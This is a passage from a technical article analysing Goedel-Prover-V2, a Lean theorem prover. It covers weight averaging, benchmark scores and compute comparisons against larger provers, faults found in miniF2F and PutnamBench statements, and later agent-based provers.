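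This is a common effect of training language models to reason. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies that observed it in reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that pass@1 improved reliably during fine-tuning while the score for many attempts fell rapidly. Averaging the latest weights with weights from early in training restored almost all of the lost performance.

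The V2 team used the same remedy. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine its output. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the base model and θ for those of the trained model, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.70 in the trained model. With α = 0.8, its new value is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.66. The same calculation applies to every other weight.

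Averaging produces a single model of the same size, which takes no more compute to run than either original. Combining the outputs of two models requires running both and having Lean check the proofs from each. In the two-problem example, 16 attempts from each model would almost certainly solve the first problem and would solve the second with a probability of about 81%. The averaged model's success rate can't be calculated this way, because a network's success rate is not a simple function of its weights. The averaged model might be better or worse than both originals, so the team had to find a good value of α by experiment.

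They tried α = 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on models taken from steps 60, 80 and 90 of reinforcement learning, so the trained model made up between 60% and 90% of each average. The paper describes α here as the weight of the base model, but this must be a slip, since it contradicts the paper's own formula and the discussion of the results equates a lower α with more of the base model.

As α increased, pass@1 rose, while pass@32 first rose and then fell, so the best mixture for 32 attempts contained more of the base model than the best mixture for one. Averaging affected pass@32 more with self-correction than without it. Dang and colleagues also improved pass@1 by averaging, but the V2 team had to give up some single-attempt accuracy to get more varied attempts.

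Averaging may also have helped training, because the team started reinforcement learning from an averaged model. A model with more varied attempts should solve more of the hard problems at least once in eight tries, and those are the problems it can still learn from. Dang and colleagues also got better results from reinforcement learning, with less data, when they started from averaged weights.

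## The results against much larger models

In the summer of 2025, Goedel-Prover-V2 outscored open provers several times its size on both miniF2F and PutnamBench. These are the main scores that Lin and colleagues report, with miniF2F at pass@32:

| Prover | Parameters | miniF2F | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 8 billion | 84.6% | not listed |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 32 billion | 88.1% | 43 at pass@32 |
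| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with repair | 32 billion | 90.4% | 57 at pass@32, 86 at pass@184 |
| Kimina-Prover-70B | 70 billion | 84.0% | not listed |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 671 billion | 82.4% | 22 at pass@32, 47 at pass@1024 |
| Seed-Prover (closed) | not listed | not listed | 331, number of attempts unclear |

The 8-billion-parameter model leads DeepSeek's by 2.2 percentage points, or about five of the 244 problems. The lead is small given the reported uncertainty of 0.6 points in each score, but it persists with more attempts (90.2% against 88.9% at pass@8192). The 32-billion-parameter model leads by about 14 problems in standard mode, and at pass@32 it solves nearly twice as many Putnam problems as DeepSeek's. Kimina-Prover-70B, released at about the same time as V2, scores almost the same as the smaller V2 model. With extra reinforcement learning at test time it reached 92.2%, the same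 as V2's best score without repair, but Lin and colleagues list its budget as unknown.

Some of these figures differ between sources. Goedel-LM's download page first reported 83.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, which would place it just below Kimina-Prover-70B instead of just above, and the team said only that it matched DeepSeek's prover. The V2 paper's introduction gives 44 Putnam problems for the larger model in standard mode, while its results table gives 43. Ren and colleagues count 49 Putnam problems out of 658 for DeepSeek's prover, and they tested it on a version of miniF2F with one more corrected statement. None of these differences puts DeepSeek's prover ahead of V2 at the same number of attempts, though the smaller V2 model would lead it by only 0.6 points at 83.0%.

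ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved nearly four times as many Putnam problems as V2 did at its best. Lin and colleagues note that Seed-Prover is not open and probably used far more computation. They claim first place on PutnamBench only among open models.

### What "80 times smaller" measures

DeepSeek's prover has 84 times as many parameters as the smaller V2 model, but it uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. The model uses only a few experts for each token, so DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

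Both Goedel-Prover-V2 models use all their parameters for every token. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so DeepSeek's model needs four to five times as much as the 8-billion-parameter model, although it has about 80 times as many parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model needs only about 14% less than DeepSeek's.

The ratio of 80 is fair for memory, because a computer has to store all the experts even if it uses only a few at a time. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's prover takes up 671 gigabytes, while the two V2 models take up 8 and 32 gigabytes. A university group can run either V2 model on a single 80-gigabyte processor, but would need at least nine for DeepSeek's.

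The computation needed for an attempt also depends on its length. Leang and colleagues found that on PutnamBench, V2's first proofs averaged about 18,400 tokens, first repairs 21,600 and second repairs 23,800. (Together these exceed the 40,000-token limit in the V2 paper, so the settings probably differed.) At 18,400 tokens, a first proof from the 32-billion-parameter model takes less computation than one from DeepSeek's prover only if DeepSeek's proofs average more than about 15,900 tokens. Either model could therefore use more computation than the other when their pass@32 scores are equal.

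The best evidence that V2 is efficient is that, with repair, it solved 57 Putnam problems with 32 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek's prover solved 47 with 1,024. Even if every V2 attempt went through both repairs at the lengths that Leang and colleagues measured, DeepSeek's attempts would have to average fewer than about 1,700 tokens to use less computation. This is very unlikely for a model that reasons at length before writing a proof. At pass@184, where V2 solved 86 problems, that threshold rises to about 9,900 tokens, so the saving is less certain.

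### Faults in the benchmarks

Lin and colleagues found their three faulty miniF2F statements by comparing the Olympiad problems in miniF2F with the same problems in MathOlympiadBench. In the 1981 problem, three rules define the function f for natural numbers x and y:

- f(0, y) = y + 1
- f(x + 1, 0) = f(x, 1)
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))

The solution takes one value of x at a time. For x = 1, the second rule gives f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 2, and the third gives f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 1, so f(1, y) = y + 2. The same method gives f(2, y) = 2y + 3 and then f(3, y) = 2^(y + 3) − 3. For x = 4, the third rule now gives

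f(4, y + 1) = f(3, f(4, y)) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3.

The miniF2F problem is only to prove this equation. To get the answer, f(4, 1981), we also need f(4, 0) = f(3, 1) = 13. Adding 3 gives 16, which is 2^(2^2), a tower of three twos. Each increase of y by 1 adds another 2 to the tower, so f(4, 1981) is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3.

Lin and colleagues say this kind of change can make a proof substantially easier. Here the missing step is a short induction, so most of the work remains. MathOlympiadBench requires the final number and wraps it in a function called "no_eval", presumably to stop Lean from trying to compute it.

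The third fault is in a 1962 problem, which asks for all real x with √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2. miniF2F requires the prover to show only that every solution lies in a certain interval, not that every number in the interval is a solution. The accompanying text also puts another square root around the whole left side of the inequality.

MathOlympiadBench has 158 International Olympiad problems, 131 from the Olympiad's shortlists, 68 from national competitions and 3 puzzles. The team took them from two existing Lean collections and edited them so that each has a single theorem and a matching description in words. The larger V2 model also beat DeepSeek's and Kimina's large models on this benchmark. But the formal statements can be easier than the original problems because they include the answer. For example, the answer to a 1981 problem is an exponential tower of twos, which contestants had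 to find themselves but the prover is given and only has to prove correct.

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked every statement in the original miniF2F and found that more than half did not match their descriptions in words. They produced two corrected versions. One keeps the answers in the statements, and the other follows the original competitions, so that the prover has to choose or find the answer. They tested several provers at pass@32, including one they call "Goedel-V2", apparently the 8-billion-parameter model:

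| miniF2F test set | Goedel-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| Corrected, with answers | 74.2% | 68.1% |
| Corrected, competition form | 72.5% | 64.4% |

Thirteen of the original test statements were impossible to prove, which lowered V2's score; it solved eight of them after they were corrected. Errors that simplified other problems raised its score. Of 45 problems that Ospanov and colleagues call excessively simplified, V2 solved 42 in the original form and 36 in the corrected form with answers. Of 40 that were less severely simplified, it solved 37 before correction and 33 after.

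V2 lost only two problems in these three groups, although its total fell by 19. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the same groups account for 12 of the 13 problems lost. Something other than the removal of simplifications must have contributed to V2's drop, perhaps a difference in how it ran. V2 stays ahead of the DeepSeek model on all three versions, but Ospanov and colleagues did not test the 671-billion-parameter model from the headline comparison, so we don't know how V2 would compare with it on corrected statements.

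Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a proof that something was wrong. Many of the warnings involve Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and a translation that overlooks this can change the meaning of a problem. The version of the miniF2F test set that Lin and colleagues used, which the Kimina team had already partly corrected, had 37 warnings and one proven fault. This is reassuring about impossible statements, but it gives little evidence about problems like the 1981 one, whose formal statement is true but weaker than the original problem.

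As part of the audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues also corrected 20 unprovable statements from four datasets by hand and compared provers' results before and after. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover and Kimina's 8-billion-parameter prover had solved none of the original statements, but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected ones, respectively. Scores fell, however, on a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, because its original statements were too weak.

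They also describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20 that could make an incomplete proof look complete if it used the command "apply?". At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lin and colleagues tested Goedel-Prover-V2 on Lean 4.9, which has the same bug, so its proofs are worth rechecking with a newer checker.

Leang and colleagues examined a different concern, that provers may have learned solutions to well-known test problems. They used a language model to write two altered versions of each miniF2F test problem. The larger V2 model scored 83.6% on these, 4.5 points below its usual score. Some alterations generalize the original problem and could make it harder, so the drop is only weak evidence of memorization. Leang and colleagues' own 32-billion-parameter prover dropped slightly more, by 4.8 points, even though its training included alterations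 of the same kind.

### Provers since August 2025

That prover, Pythagoras-Prover, also writes whole proofs and is V2's closest successor in design. The 4-billion-parameter version scores 86.1% on miniF2F at pass@32, ahead of V2's 8-billion-parameter model, and the 32-billion-parameter version scores 89.8%. Leang and colleagues describe the smaller version as 167 times smaller than DeepSeek's prover, but DeepSeek's prover uses only about nine times as many parameters per token.

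On PutnamBench, which had grown to 672 problems, the larger Pythagoras-Prover model solved 48 at pass@32 and 93 at pass@2048. The Pythagoras-Prover paper argues that the model also beats V2 with repair at equal compute, solving 88 problems at pass@1024 against V2's 86 at pass@184. Its measure of compute counts only attention, in which the model compares each new token with all earlier ones. This penalizes repair, which works from long inputs. If we count generated tokens instead, Pythagoras-Prover used about 19 million per problem and V2 about 12 million, so V2 may still need less compute.

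By then, agents were scoring much higher. In these systems, a language model works on a proof over many rounds, calling Lean and searching its library.

| System | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with repair (August 2025) | 86 of 644 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B (2026) | 93 of 672 |
| Goedel-Architect (2026) | 508 of 672, or 597 with proofs in words |
| Aleph Prover (January 2026) | 668 of 672 |
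| EasyProver (2026) | 669 of 672 |
| Aleph Prover (August 2026) | 672 of 672 |

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that this closed system led the leaderboard on January 6, 2026 with 668 problems, when the previous best was 581. It solved 500 with a limit of $100 per problem, another 137 with a limit of $300, and 31 more in a later run. Logical Intelligence says the system also produced counterexamples to 15 PutnamBench statements. Logical Intelligence later reported that the system had solved all 672 problems by August 25, at an average of about $74 and six hours each, and that the most expensive proof cost $1,469.

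EasyProver did almost as well without any special training. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the system, which is built around Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5. An agent can hand parts of a problem to copies of itself, which start with an empty context and return only their results. The hardest proofs took more than 300 of these sub-agents. By October 2026 the top score on PutnamBench's live leaderboard was 100%, so the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest systems.

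Much simpler agents also do far better than V2. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model proposes a proof, reads Lean's response, keeps notes on what failed and tries again. On 100 Putnam problems with Claude Opus 4.5, revising proofs using feedback gave the largest gain, ahead of the notes and library search tools. V2's repair mode also revises proofs using feedback, but with only two revisions and a much smaller model.

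*Gödel's Poetry* uses V2 as one part of a larger system, and by default it also uses V2's formalizer. When V2's direct attempts fail, GPT-5 writes an outline with gaps, and V2 tries to prove each gap as a separate theorem. If that fails, the system splits the gap again, up to 20 levels deep by default. Without splitting, the system scores 90.4% on miniF2F, the same as V2 with repair. The paper's abstract says that splitting improves this significantly but gives no figure. In the paper's own example, GPT-5 divides the theorem that there are infinitely many primes into five claims, but the fifth is the original theorem. This split helps only if the prover can use the other four claims to prove the fifth.

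### The team's later systems

Several members of the V2 team have since worked on proving that computer programs are correct. Goedel-Code-Prover (2026), whose last author is Chi Jin, trains a model to break a claim about a program into smaller lemmas that Lean can check. Ganguly and colleagues list its scores as 68.8% on VERINA, 54.0% on CLEVER and 62.3% on AlgoVeri. Earlier neural provers scored between 16% and 26% on these benchmarks, even with four times as many attempts. EasyProver later settled every VERINA and AlgoVeri task, though its count includes claims it disproved.

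For mathematics, the group moved from training a prover to organizing the work of an existing model. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which shares seven authors with V2, uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open general-purpose model, with no further training. The model first writes a blueprint, a set of definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem, with a list of the earlier results that each lemma may use. It then tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean and a search tool. When it fails to prove a lemma, it marks the statement as apparently false, with a checked counterexample if it found one, or as too hard to prove. It then revises the whole blueprint, keeps the lemmas it has already proved and starts another round.

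Goedel-Architect solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F test problems and 508 Putnam problems at pass@1. One attempt here means one blueprint with up to 8 revisions on miniF2F or 16 on PutnamBench, so it isn't comparable to one attempt by V2. The first blueprints solved 200 Putnam problems, and revisions added the other 308. The whole PutnamBench run cost $294. With proofs in ordinary language as a guide and up to four attempts, the system solved 597 Putnam problems for about $986. It also proved the last two miniF2F problems with the same kind of guidance.

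DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, fewer than half as many as V2's 32-billion-parameter model.

Chung and colleagues also tested the system on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held after the training data for every model they used had been collected. The system solved three of the six problems, each with help from a natural-language proof by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.
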